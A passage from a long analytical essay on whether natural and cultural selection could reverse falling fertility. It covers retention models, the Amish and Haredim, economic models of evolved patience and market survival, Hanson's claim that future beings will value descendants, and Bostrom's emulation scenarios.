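| Low-fertility adults | 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.2475 |

Whatever mixture of types the population starts with, the proportions settle down after some generations. From then on, both types multiply by the same factor in each generation. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, written λ, and it is the larger solution of a quadratic equation. The coefficient 1.2075 is 0.96 + 0.2475, and the last term is 0.96 × 0.2475 − 0.0825 × 0.24:

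λ² − 1.2075λ + 0.2178 = 0

λ = (1.2075 + √(1.2075² − 4 × 0.2178)) / 2 ≈ 0.987

The population therefore shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. By this stage, about three quarters of women are the high-fertility type. They have enough daughters to replace themselves, but too many of those daughters switch.

If 85% of high-fertility women's daughters stay, instead of 80%, the first column of the matrix becomes 1.02 and 0.18. The equation is then:

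λ² − 1.2675λ + 0.2376 = 0

λ ≈ 1.039

The population now grows by almost 4% per generation. It breaks even at a retention rate of about 81.3%, so a small change in the share of children who follow their parents can determine whether the population grows or dies out.

The example refutes the claim that inherited family size guarantees growth, but it does not show that populations will shrink. Arenberg and colleagues say that high-fertility groups with good enough retention may still arise. They also acknowledge that fixed chances of switching fit religion or lifestyle better than genes, although they give another example of decline in which transmission depends on whom people marry. And a model with two types leaves out competition from a third. If a small sect had the same 1.2 daughters per woman but kept 95% of them, it would grow by at least 14% per generation. Even if it started with very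 few members, it would eventually make the whole population grow.

Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that high-fertility groups will stay above replacement, the level of fertility that keeps a population's size constant. They used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries that account for about 60% of the world's births. In all but two of the countries, women born later had fewer children on average by the age of 30 than women born earlier. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and found the same decline in every group.

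Most of these groups started with large families, so the data can't show where the decline will stop. Broad categories, such as educated Muslim women in the rural south, could also include smaller communities whose fertility is not falling. But the evidence counts against treating a group's present fertility as a fixed trait. For example, religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

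### How strong the effect has been so far

Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured how much average fertility rises because large families contribute more daughters to the next generation. Using data on more than half a million women in 40 developing countries, Vogl compared actual fertility with what it would have been if every mother had contributed the same number of daughters. The effect raised fertility by about 4% where women averaged fewer than three children.

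For a population averaging 2.5 children, that is 0.1 children per generation, about a third of what Collins and Page assumed. Vogl's figure also includes all the ways daughters come to resemble their mothers, much of which is due to schooling. At 0.1 children per generation, fertility would take six generations, or about 180 years, to rise from 1.5 to the replacement level of about 2.1. At 0.3, it would take about 60 years. Both calculations assume that nothing else changes.

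The effect was weaker in the early stages of the fall in birth rates, and sometimes reversed. In the older African cohorts with the strongest reversal, a woman with ten siblings could expect a third of a child fewer than a woman with none. Large families had often been better off, and their daughters stayed in school longer and had fewer children. Later, educated parents had small families too, so daughters' family sizes again resembled their mothers'. In recent cohorts in the Andes, a woman with ten siblings could expect one more child than a woman with none. Selection can therefore change direction within a generation when the link between education and family size changes.

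The effect may not keep growing as countries get richer. Most earlier studies of developed countries found that the link between parents' and children's family sizes was stable or getting stronger. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (2019) found that the link has weakened in France. After allowing for social background, it was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among women born in the late 1920s.

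Recent birth rates have not followed the forecast. Collins and a co-author suggested in 2013 that a small rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a lasting recovery. US births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 69.5 in 2007 to 53.1 in 2025, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad-Based Across Education Levels*. That is a fall of more than 23% in 18 years. Over the same period, selection at Collins and Page's rate would raise fertility by about 9% in a population averaging two children.

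Annual fertility rates can exaggerate a decline if women are having children later rather than having fewer. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, avoid this by counting the children women have over their whole lives. Wherever this number has fallen low, it has not recovered. They conclude that low fertility will probably persist for a long time.

A May 2026 forecast, *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, is only slightly more encouraging. It covers 44 populations in which women had fewer than 1.5 children on average in 2023. In its central projections, fertility rises modestly on average by 2038 but remains below 1.5 in all 44.

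Selection could still drive a recovery. Two or three generations of low fertility is a short time, and without selection the fall might have been steeper. But if those who forecast a recovery can attribute any continued decline to new shocks, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their forecast.

### Lifestyles that people copy from one another

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) combines selection and copying in one model, which separates the lifestyle a person prefers from the one they have. In the model, people get their preferences from their parents but can adopt lifestyles from anyone they see.

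As Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, the model starts with a population in which 80% of people would prefer a lifestyle with few children. Nobody around them lives that way, so they have nobody to copy and have large families. When somebody introduces such a lifestyle, the 80% adopt it quickly and the birth rate collapses. The other 20% see it too but don't want it. They keep having large families and their children inherit their preferences, so after enough generations their descendants are the majority and fertility recovers.

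In a second version, new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. A family that resisted one might be attracted by the next, so no group stays resistant for long and fertility can remain low. Whether fertility recovers depends on how quickly people invent attractive ways to live with few children. Nobody knows how to forecast that, but it would be surprising if a rich and inventive society stopped producing such lifestyles.

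The 80% is a starting assumption, and the result depends on some people having a lasting preference for large families. The idea that people copy each other has better support. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) reviews studies in which one person's decision to have a child affects the decisions of relatives, colleagues and friends.

Attitudes can also change too quickly for genes to be responsible. In *Falling Fertility*, Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026) examined why people now intend to have fewer children. The largest contributor over a decade was a fall in the share of people who think that men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life. The capacity to want children could hardly have changed in that time. People changed their view of how much children matter to a good life, and selection would have to outpace changes of that kind.

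### The Amish and the Haredim

Two religious groups in rich countries still have very large families. The Amish are a Christian people in North America who restrict their use of modern technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), they number 421,200, 32% more than in 2017. They have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the young people join the church. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) found a rate of just over six children per woman in two independent data sets.

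An Amish woman with five children has, on average, about 2.5 daughters. If 85% of them stay Amish, that leaves about 2.1 Amish daughters per woman, so the group more than doubles every generation, almost entirely without converts. At five children per woman, retention would have to fall to about 40% before the growth stopped. If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, roughly their recent pace, they would outnumber the present population of the United States in about two centuries. This is not a forecast, because the Amish would run out of affordable farmland long before then, and their way of life might not survive the change.

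The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, make up about an eighth of Israel's population. One research institute's 2025 yearbook puts their fertility rate at 6.5 children per woman, according to Israel National News. Another institute's report, described in Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*, puts it at 6.1, the lowest in 43 years. The Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) projects that it will fall to 4.3 by the end of the 2030s.

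About 13% of people born between 1957 and 1961 who grew up Haredi no longer identify as Haredi, according to The Times of Israel's *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'*. The share fell to around 7.5% as the community became more closed, and has since been rising. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, found that among people born between 1993 and 1997, leaving was ten times as common as joining.

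Losses on this scale slow the group's growth without stopping it. An official projection estimated that Israel would have about 50 Haredim for every 100 other Jews in 2059. When the Taub Center (2020) allowed for 15% of Haredim leaving, the figure fell to about 35. Even if Haredi women had only 4.3 children on average and 15% of those children left, each woman would have about 1.8 daughters who stayed Haredi.

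Both groups therefore easily meet the condition for growth in Arenberg and colleagues' model. It is much less certain whether they would still meet it after becoming a large part of a country. Both depend on a surrounding society for markets, medicine and defence, and a Haredi majority could not rely on other people's taxes and military service as much as Haredim do now. Isolation also helps keep children in the group, and it might be hard to preserve if the group had to run a modern state.

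Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, are more confident. In their simulations, groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows. But *You can make future population decline* (2026), a critical blog post by an economist, notes that their simulated US population grows when they divide it by religion and shrinks when they divide it by race. For religious groups they use completed family sizes, which reflect births over the past twenty years or more, while for racial groups they use birth rates from 2023, after a long decline. Their conclusion that the mix of groups will change is more secure than their conclusion that the total will grow.

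Hanson doubts that selection will soon reverse the fall in fertility. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that selection did not visibly do so during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or the last few centuries of falling birth rates. The ancient cases are weak evidence, because without reliable contraception a desire for children would have had much less effect on family size. The modern decline is stronger evidence. In some populations it began about 200 years ago, or six or seven generations. If selection had added 0.3 children per woman in each generation, other causes must have lowered fertility by about two children per woman more than the observed fall.

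One of the 2019 paper's authors replied below the post that cultural explanations also face a difficulty, because selection accumulates and cultural influences must keep getting stronger to offset it. The constant supply of new lifestyles that Kolk and colleagues describe is one way this might happen.

Hanson thinks a recovery in births would be good, but would not solve what he considers the deeper problem, which is that cultures tend to drift towards harmful norms. He expects that if the Amish or Haredim replaced everyone else, their culture would eventually drift too.

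### Which desire would come back

Even if fertility recovers, people might not want children any more than they do now. Collins and Page deliberately take no position on why some people have more children. The reason could be a love of children, but it could also be carelessness with contraception, skill at attracting a partner or a body that conceives easily, and selection favours all of these. In Iceland, most of the link between family size and genes for schooling came from very early births, which may have more to do with planning than with affection for children.

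Selection could restore the birth rate by strengthening the desire for children or some other trait that leads to births. Desired family size is heritable, so the desire will probably strengthen somewhat if people keep control over their fertility and the selection pressure lasts. Effortless contraception would make this more likely, because people would no longer have children through carelessness. Theorists have also asked whether selection might go further and produce a general desire for descendants.

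The Amish are growing in number through a different process. An Amish woman with seven children may have no stronger inborn desire for children than a woman in Chicago with one. Her faith and her neighbours' example give her reasons to have a large family, and her community makes it easier to raise one. If her daughter leaves the church, she may well have only two children. Groups like the Amish can change a country's birth rate within a few generations without any change in the inborn desire for children.

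Genes and religion can also spread together. In *Heritability of religion and fertility*, Collins describes a model in which a gene inclines people towards religion, and religious people have more children. If they have two or three times as many as others, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. If they have only 1.3 times as many, the gene may take several hundred generations to become dominant. The gene spreads more slowly when some people leave their religion, and its carriers may then far outnumber religious people.

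In that model, birth rates would recover because more people were inclined towards religion, even if the desire for children did not change. The recovery would last only as long as religious people kept having large families.

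## Which preferences selection favours in theory

Economists have tried to work out which preferences selection should favour if it acts for long enough, regardless of current birth rates. They began with patience, partly because a single number, the discount rate, can describe it. A person's discount rate is roughly the percentage of its value that a benefit loses for them with each year they have to wait. Someone with a rate of 2% a year would find 102 meals next year about as attractive as 100 meals now.

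### Patience and sexual reproduction

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models a population that grows until its environment can support no more people. Each generation can consume what it produces or save some of it for its descendants. Saving too little leaves a lineage's descendants poor, and saving too much leaves the current generation without enough to consume. In the model, selection eventually favours the "golden rule" of saving, the rate that gives the highest consumption a population can sustain across generations. People with these preferences act as if their grandchildren's well-being mattered as much as their own.

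In this model, the discount rate equals the long-term growth rate of the population, because a descendant born later into a growing population makes up a smaller share of the total than one born now (Collins 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). Human numbers hardly grew for most of prehistory, so the model implies that people should be almost perfectly patient on behalf of their descendants. They don't seem to be. Collins notes that savings rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden-rule level.

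Sexual reproduction might explain part of the difference. Hansson and Stuart assumed that children are genetically identical to their parents. The anthropologist Alan Rogers dropped that assumption in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). Suppose that a mother can eat some food now, or invest it so that her daughter has more to eat when she reaches the mother's present age. A given amount of food would help the daughter survive and reproduce then as much as it would help the mother now. But if a rare gene inclines the mother to invest, her daughter has only an even chance of carrying it. The investment therefore helps the gene spread only if the daughter receives more than twice what the mother gives up. A granddaughter would have to receive more than four times as much, and a great-granddaughter more than eight times.

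If T is the length of a generation in years and ρ is the growth rate of the population, selection favours a discount rate of:

i = (ln 2)/T + ρ

With generations of 30 years and no population growth, this comes to 0.693/30, or about 2.3% a year. Rogers used a generation of 28.9 years, from Taiwanese records of 1906, and got 2.4%. He noted that this is reasonably close to long-term interest rates after inflation. The match is encouraging for the theory, but it is with only one rough number, and economists have other explanations for interest rates.

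A creature that reproduced by copying itself would always pass on the gene for saving, so the chance of one half in the formula would become one. Since the logarithm of one is zero, the first term would vanish. With a chance of one half, the value of a benefit halves each generation, which divides it by 1,024 over ten generations, or about 300 years. In a stable population, a creature that copied itself would not discount the benefit to its descendants at all.

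Hanson based a forecast on this in 1997. He wrote that as people get better at exchanging information by means other than sex, the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should win out. He expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs as probability theory requires). He credited Hansson and Stuart with the factor of two per generation, but it comes from Rogers, who explained that their model lacks this factor because it doesn't include sexual reproduction.

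Rogers also asked how patience should vary with age when people can't know which of their relatives will be alive to benefit. He used records of births and deaths from populations with little or no family planning, including nineteenth-century Utah. On his figures, children should discount the future slowly, young adults very fast, and older adults at a rate in between. To a woman of 20, a benefit that arrives when she is 40 should be worth only 53% of the same benefit now. Her discount rate should be highest in the first five years, at 5.9% a year. For delays of more than 50 years, people of every age should discount at about 2% a year.

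### Doubts about the factor of two

The main criticism of Rogers came from two economists who liked his approach. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, pointed out that mothers have daughters at different ages. A woman who gave birth at 20 waits 20 years for her daughter to reach the age she is now, and a woman who gave birth at 30 waits 30. Halving the value over 20 years implies a discount rate of 3.5%, and over 30 years a rate of 2.3%. Rogers's calculation assumes that both mothers are at the point where saving a little more or a little less would be equally good, but a single market interest rate can't put them both there. In the small model Robson and Szentes built to test the argument, mothers made no such transfers to their daughters. They concluded that no particular interest rate follows from the theory.

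It is also unclear whether sexual reproduction makes people impatient. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) starts from a simpler result, in which selection favours discounting at the death rate plus the rate of population growth. Hunter-gatherers' yearly risk of death rises from about 1% at age 10 to 4% at age 60. People in experiments discount faster than this result predicts, and Rogers's factor of two seemed to offer an explanation for the difference.

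In the 2012 model, though, sex could make adults more patient. Parents divide their resources between their own survival and their newborn children. Sex halves the genetic value of a child to each parent, whether the child is born this year or next, so the halving cancels out when a parent compares the two years. But the lower value of each child also leads parents to keep more for themselves, which makes them more likely to be alive next year and gives them more reason to wait. Robson and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to Rogers's general claim and don't suggest that it must hold in every species.

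Predictions about how impatience changes with age also conflict. Rogers predicts that it peaks in early adulthood, whereas *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped over life, with the lowest rates in the middle.

Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, distinguish risks that strike individuals separately, such as a fall, from risks that strike everyone at once, such as a famine. When survival rates vary across the whole population at once, selection favours discount rates higher than the death rate plus population growth. Creatures that copy themselves exactly would probably share many weaknesses, so shared risks could matter more for them than for us. Hanson's prediction of great patience may still be right, but the models differ on how much patience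 copying would add, and even on whether it would add any.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

Hanson's other source in 1997 was a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who asked whether markets select among investors as nature selects among animals. In their model, investors gain or lose wealth rather than have children, and an investor's share of all wealth corresponds to a type's share of the population in biology.

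Each investor has a rule for how much to save and a rule for what to buy. The main result, summarised in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), is that an investor whose rules give the fastest expected growth in wealth share eventually owns nearly everything. The best possible rules are to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and to divide the savings among assets in proportion to the true probability that each will pay off. People would choose these rules if they were very patient, had accurate beliefs and had logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of their wealth adds the same satisfaction.

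A small difference in saving has large effects. Suppose that two investors buy the same assets, but one saves 90% of her wealth each round and the other saves 95%. They earn the same return on whatever they save, so the return cancels out when we compare them. Each round multiplies the first investor's wealth, relative to the second's, by 0.90/0.95. After 50 rounds:

(0.90/0.95)^50 ≈ 0.067

The first investor now has about 7% as much as the second.

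False beliefs are also expensive. Suppose that investors bet on a fair coin, and that a stake on the correct side doubles. An accurate investor puts half of her savings on heads and half on tails, so she always gets her money back. Another believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and puts 60% on heads. When it lands heads, his wealth rises by a factor of 1.2, and when it lands tails, it falls by a factor of 0.8. One of each leaves him with 1.2 × 0.8, or 96% of what he had. The average change in the logarithm of his wealth per round is:

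½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8 ≈ −0.020

If both investors started with the same amount and saved at the same rate, he has about 36% of the accurate investor's wealth after 50 rounds with equal numbers of heads and tails.

The size of this loss, 0.020, is the relative entropy of his belief, a standard measure of how far probabilities are from the truth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, subtract relative entropy from the logarithm of the investor's discount factor to get a "survival index". The discount factor is the weight an investor gives to the next round compared with this one, and for an investor with logarithmic utility it equals the fraction saved. In their model, every investor whose index is below the highest one eventually consumes almost nothing.

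On this index, patience can make up for error. Saving 90% instead of 95% worsens an investor's index by 0.054 per round, more than twice as much as the false belief about the coin does. So an investor who is wrong about the coin and saves 95% will eventually take nearly all the wealth from one who is right about it and saves 90%. Market prices will then reflect the false belief.

### Whether markets favour one attitude to risk

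Hanson took the 1992 paper to mean that selection favours logarithmic utility, and therefore a particular degree of caution. Repeated betting at fixed odds shows why. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, but a winning stake on either side doubles. Someone who wants the highest average wealth bets everything on heads in every round, and loses it all the first time the coin lands tails. A very cautious bettor puts half on each side and never gains anything. A bettor with logarithmic utility follows what gamblers call the Kelly rule, putting 75% on heads and 25% on tails. Three heads and one tail then multiply her wealth by 1.5³ × 0.5, or about 1.7.

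Later work showed that the conclusion depends on whether investors can choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, points out that the 1992 result about logarithmic investors compares people with the same savings rule. If none of them is a logarithmic investor, the most prosperous need not be those who predict best. Sandroni found that when investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy, the survivors among the equally patient are those with accurate beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk.

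Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. Only patience and beliefs determine who survives, so bold and timid investors with the same survival index have the same prospects. This is because, when people trade freely, the ratio between two investors' marginal utilities (the value each puts on one more unit of consumption) drifts at a rate that depends only on their survival indices. If the drift goes on forever, one investor's marginal utility must grow without limit, which happens only when that investor is consuming almost nothing.

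This result requires the total amount available to consume to stay within fixed limits, and Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if it grows too fast. It also requires complete markets, in which people can insure against everything. Real markets are incomplete, so attitudes to risk can matter again and sensible people can lose out. For example, if foolish optimists push up the price of an asset, rational investors may decide that saving is a bad deal and consume more now. That is the right choice for them, but their share of the wealth shrinks to nothing.

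So these models give no good reason to expect that people in the distant future will share one attitude to risk. There is better reason to expect them to be patient, because patience helps an investor in nearly all versions of the models. However, the last example shows that even patient people can be priced out of saving.

The models are also about who owns wealth, which limits what they imply about human desires. A thrifty investor's children may be spendthrifts. Selection on wealth would change what people want only if those who inherit or control the wealth keep the habits that built it, and a trust with a fixed investment policy might do that better than a family. An institution that serves its owners well may still not last. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, described in Blume and Easley's survey, firms that maximise the expected value of dividends keep only limited reserves,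 so a long enough run of losses ruins them.

### Hanson's argument that people will come to value descendants directly

Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) makes the much broader prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply want to have more descendants, and will know that they want this. He calls it one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

Selection favours creatures that do whatever leaves the most descendants in the long run. If we describe such creatures as having beliefs and values, they should act as if their beliefs were accurate and they valued having more descendants than their rivals. But they needn't have that value. An animal that wants only food, safety and mates may behave just like one that is trying to have as many descendants as possible, as long as it lives where its ancestors lived.

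Changing environments break this match, as contraception did for the desire for sex. Selection could produce a dislike of the pill, but that would take many generations, and a new contraceptive might then require a new dislike. People who knew they wanted descendants could work out what to do about each invention as it appeared. Hanson therefore expects a simple, abstract value to do better than a collection of particular desires when environments are diverse and changeable. Human beings can already think abstractly about most things, but in his view they haven't done much of it with their own values, which remain "a big mess of opaque habits and desires".

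He thinks the conclusion holds for both biological and artificial descendants, and under any social system that leaves room for selection. If a world government decided who could reproduce, for instance, selection would favour people who were good at gaining its approval, and they would seek influence as a means to having descendants. The same goes for communities or work teams that reproduce as units. The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution, but he thinks the drawbacks would be too great.

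Hanson also applies the argument to good deeds. Someone who builds a useful bridge helps civilisation now. But if the effort leaves people with the builder's inclinations with fewer descendants than their rivals, fewer of them will be around to build bridges later. He asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future. The argument depends on the inclination passing mainly from parents to children, but a bridge-builder who inspires other people's children may leave more bridge-builders behind than one with a large family.

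The hardest step in the argument is from acting as if one valued descendants to actually valuing them. Selection acts on behaviour, so it favours a direct desire for descendants over a set of indirect desires only if the direct desire leads to better actions often enough to matter. That seems plausible for creatures that plan well and constantly face new situations, but less so for creatures whose problems mostly repeat.

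Hanson doesn't say when a desire for descendants would evolve. If Tooby and Cosmides are right about how complex desires evolve, a new one would take far longer than a few thousand years. But a desire for descendants might need little new mental machinery, because people already understand what a descendant is and some already care a good deal about continuing their family line. Selection could begin by strengthening that motive.

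The meaning of "more descendants" is also unclear. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, objects that natural selection works on inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives such as nieces and nephews. The commenter adds that the right measure for future beings will depend on how they reproduce. Hanson treats the weighting of different kinds of descendants as a detail, but it could make a large difference to how such people lived. If Rogers is right, a parent that reproduced sexually and had evolved values would care half as much about benefiting a grandchild as a child, while a being that copied itself would care equally about both.

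### Whether limited minds do better with many drives

Symons's comparison with a chess program whose only rule is "win" also counts against Hanson's prediction, because the rule "have more descendants" doesn't help anyone decide what to eat. Useful feedback would also come far too late, because people die before they can know how many great-great-grandchildren they will have.

*Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) gives a formal model of how pleasure evolves. In the model, the best design has feelings that change most sharply where choices come up often and mistakes do serious damage to fitness. Netzer uses this to explain why people's short-run and long-run interests conflict. Such a design would make people feel strongly about today's food and much less strongly about the size of their family in two centuries.

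Hanson's argument allows for some of this, since his prediction is about minds that reason better than ours. A mind can also have both one main aim and many drives. Good chess players want to win, but they also have a trained dislike of leaving their queen exposed. Future people could want descendants and still get hungry and lonely, using those feelings as quick guides and overruling them when they are wrong. Many evolved desires would then survive, but people would act on them only when that helped them have descendants.

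Another reader of Hanson's blog imagines two groups of equal size. Members of one care about descendants as much as possible (10 out of 10) but are bad at getting what they want (2 out of 10). Members of the other care less (4) but are far more capable (8). If the capable group grows to 95% of the population, average concern for descendants falls from 7 to a little over 4, even though selection has been at work throughout. The example shows that selection acts on many traits at once. It doesn't refute a prediction about the long run, because some people in the capable group will eventually care more about descendants than their neighbours do, and they should then spread. They would fail to spread only if caring more made them less capable.

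### When it pays to be known for wanting something else

Caring more about leaving descendants can lead someone to leave fewer when other people know what they want. Suppose two people have to agree on how to split some food, and one is known to reject unfair offers even when it means going hungry. The other then has good reason to offer a fair split. Someone known to care only about leaving more descendants would accept any offer better than nothing, and so would get worse offers. Economists who model the evolution of preferences have found that selection usually favours something other than plain self-interest when people can see each other's preferences, but tends to favour self-interest when preferences are hidden.

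People with a sincere attachment to fairness, or to a friend, could therefore leave more descendants than people who directly desire descendants. Hanson might answer that a clever person trying to maximise descendants would fake the attachment. Faking works only if it is hard to detect, and people put a lot of effort into detecting it.

The attachments that selection favours also depend on what everyone else is like, so there may be more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium. Honesty is an advantage in a society that shuns cheats but may not be in one full of them. Hanson accepted this point in a note added to his post, writing that there may be an equilibrium in which the people who reproduce most are also those who best serve some other set of values. But he doubts that anyone could maintain the conditions for it for long, and he thinks the equilibrium itself might drift towards different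 values.

Some markets never settle into a stable state. Blume and Easley describe an earlier model of theirs in which the most profitable kind of firm depends on how much capital the other kinds have. Wealth can keep moving between kinds of firm, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. If selection on values works in a similar way, there may be no final set of values.

### Holding territory instead of multiplying

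Hanson measures success by numbers of descendants, but a large population may control very little. The bacteria in people's guts, for example, vastly outnumber people, and few people see this as a problem. One commenter on his blog, citing territorial animals, suggests that most future beings will be small and care mainly about copying themselves, while most resources will belong to beings that care about holding them.

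The market models support part of this. In Blume and Easley's work, the investors who end up with the wealth have no descendants. They get it by saving more and judging probabilities better, and someone with no interest in reproduction could do both.

Hanson's general position suggests a reply. Beings that hold territory have to defend it, repair themselves and replace what they lose. If only their rivals expand into new territory, their share shrinks even if nobody attacks them. They would therefore be under pressure to grow, and growth by an owner of resources may look much like reproduction. This reply is weaker if the available territory is already full, because there is nothing left to expand into and a well-defended owner could last a very long time.

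But this objection gives little reason to hope that present human desires will last. The winners would care about holding territory, which is hardly closer to wanting friends and children than caring about descendants is. They could keep other desires as well if their position were secure enough.

Another commenter mentions designed beings. Their makers might leave out any wish to reproduce, to avoid conflict, just as most worker bees raise no young of their own. Hanson's remarks about groups apply here, so if the groups compete, selection should favour those that value their own reproduction, even if no single member does. A member's desires would then depend on what was useful to the group and might be quite varied.

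### Callard's distinction between desires and the good

In *Purposes*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard questions Hanson's starting point. She separates motivations, which evolution can explain, from purposes, which concern what a person takes to be good. A hungry person feels pulled towards food but can still ask whether eating would be good. Callard also denies that evolution has goals for anyone to share or reject, just as a hill has no goal of collecting round stones at the bottom.

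Hanson accepts the hill analogy, but says that if the stones had goals, we should expect those at the bottom to have goals that led them to roll. Similarly, if a creature decides how to act by asking what is good, selection will shape its idea of the good.

This is a fair reply about where the idea comes from, but it doesn't settle what people who use the idea will conclude. A general ability to ask what is good may have helped our ancestors reproduce, and it may still lead some people to decide that they shouldn't have children. Selection can then act against people who tend to reach that conclusion, but only slowly, and only if the tendency runs in families.

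Callard suggests that evolution has "a light touch". She thinks she could have children, raise them and do something for her grandchildren with about a quarter of her time, leaving the rest for things like writing a book on Socrates. Hanson answers that this freedom comes from living in an unusually rich era. Someone who had felt from a young age a strong urge to have as many children as possible could have had three times as many as Callard, and could now be paying for the grandchildren's childcare. Feeling little pressure now doesn't show that selection has stopped, since people with the stronger urge would still leave more descendants.

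Her best argument is that a culture needs people to carry it but doesn't have to maximise their number. She compares this to money, which people need for nearly everything, though few try to make as much of it as they can. She imagines a town devoted to getting the world to wear pink and purple. The colours could spread everywhere even if the town were destroyed and forgotten. She also doesn't want her own book copied unchanged for centuries, and hopes to keep improving its ideas herself.

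Hanson replies that cultural habits survive in packages, just as a car firm's marketing and manufacturing departments have to grow together. Pink and purple might spread, but the town's habit of promoting them would die with the town. Any lasting package needs people who hold jobs, stay healthy and have children, and in the long run a culture without enough fertility "will go away". He is surely right about a culture that depends on its own members' children. But many cultures recruit from outside, as cities and universities do, and low-fertility lifestyles have spread by attracting people who grew up in larger families. Such a culture can last as long as some other group has more children than it retains as members.

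## Play, love and conscious experience under stronger competition

Selection on human desires is slow partly because humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes around fifteen years to mature. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers what might happen if reproduction became almost instant. He describes two futures in which competition then removes most of what makes life worth living.

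Both begin with emulations. An emulation, or upload, is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as the person would. To make one, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and build a computer model of every neuron and connection. Anyone with enough hardware could then copy the model like any other file.

### Minds that outsource their thinking

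In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", researchers learn to separate emulated minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An emulation that needs to do its accounts rents time on an excellent arithmetic module instead of keeping its own. Later it does the same for language, and finally it pays an "executive" module to scan its goals and run its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more and spread. Some emulations would rather do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

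Such an economy might end up containing nobody who is conscious. Bostrom points out that we don't usually think a company has feelings beyond those of its staff, or that a surgeon who removes a diseased piece of brain harms that piece. A civilisation made up entirely of such unconscious things could be rich and brilliant, with nobody there to benefit. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological people, since he thinks a conscious machine could matter as much as a conscious human. Slate Star Codex's blog post *Ascended Economy?* similarly describes an economy with all the usual signs of growth, in which banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms that sell only to each other.

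Outsourcing also has drawbacks. Economists explain the existence of firms partly by the trouble of finding, paying and checking outside suppliers, and Bostrom accepts that the same might be true of minds. If an arithmetic module works well only with a language module made to fit it, the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no reason to be confident of this. The human mind evolved in a brain that cannot copy its parts or send thoughts directly to another brain, and the best design for software may be very different.

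It is more doubtful that outsourcing would end consciousness. People already leave arithmetic to calculators and are no less conscious for it. Nobody knows what consciousness requires, so nobody knows whether a bundle of rented modules would feel anything. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a more direct way to the same result. Competition might replace emulations with artificial minds less and less like brains, and pleasure and pain might disappear because explicit goals motivate such minds better.

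### Conscious workers who never stop

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything people now enjoy. If minds that work nonstop at drab tasks are the most successful in a future economy, selection will favour minds that do nothing else.

How bad this would be depends on how the workers feel, and in the *Superintelligence* excerpt Bostrom warns against judging that by imagining ourselves in their place. An emulation's owners could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever mood made it most productive. If the most productive mood were joyful eagerness, the workers might live in something close to paradise, but it might instead be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

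People in a worldwide survey rated their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that moderate cheerfulness has been adaptive. This is a little reassuring, but Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have been adaptive because it made people popular, by giving the impression that they were healthy and well liked. An employer who could inspect a worker's condition directly would not need that impression, so cheerfulness might lose this advantage.

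### What both scenarios assume

Both scenarios require copying to be cheap enough to drive incomes down to near subsistence, which for an emulation is the cost of its hardware and energy. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has outgrown the population for two centuries because people want few children and can't have them quickly. Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days. Suppose emulations start out earning 1,000 times what they need, their number doubles every week, and the economy doubles every month. Income per head would halve about every nine days and reach subsistence in three months.

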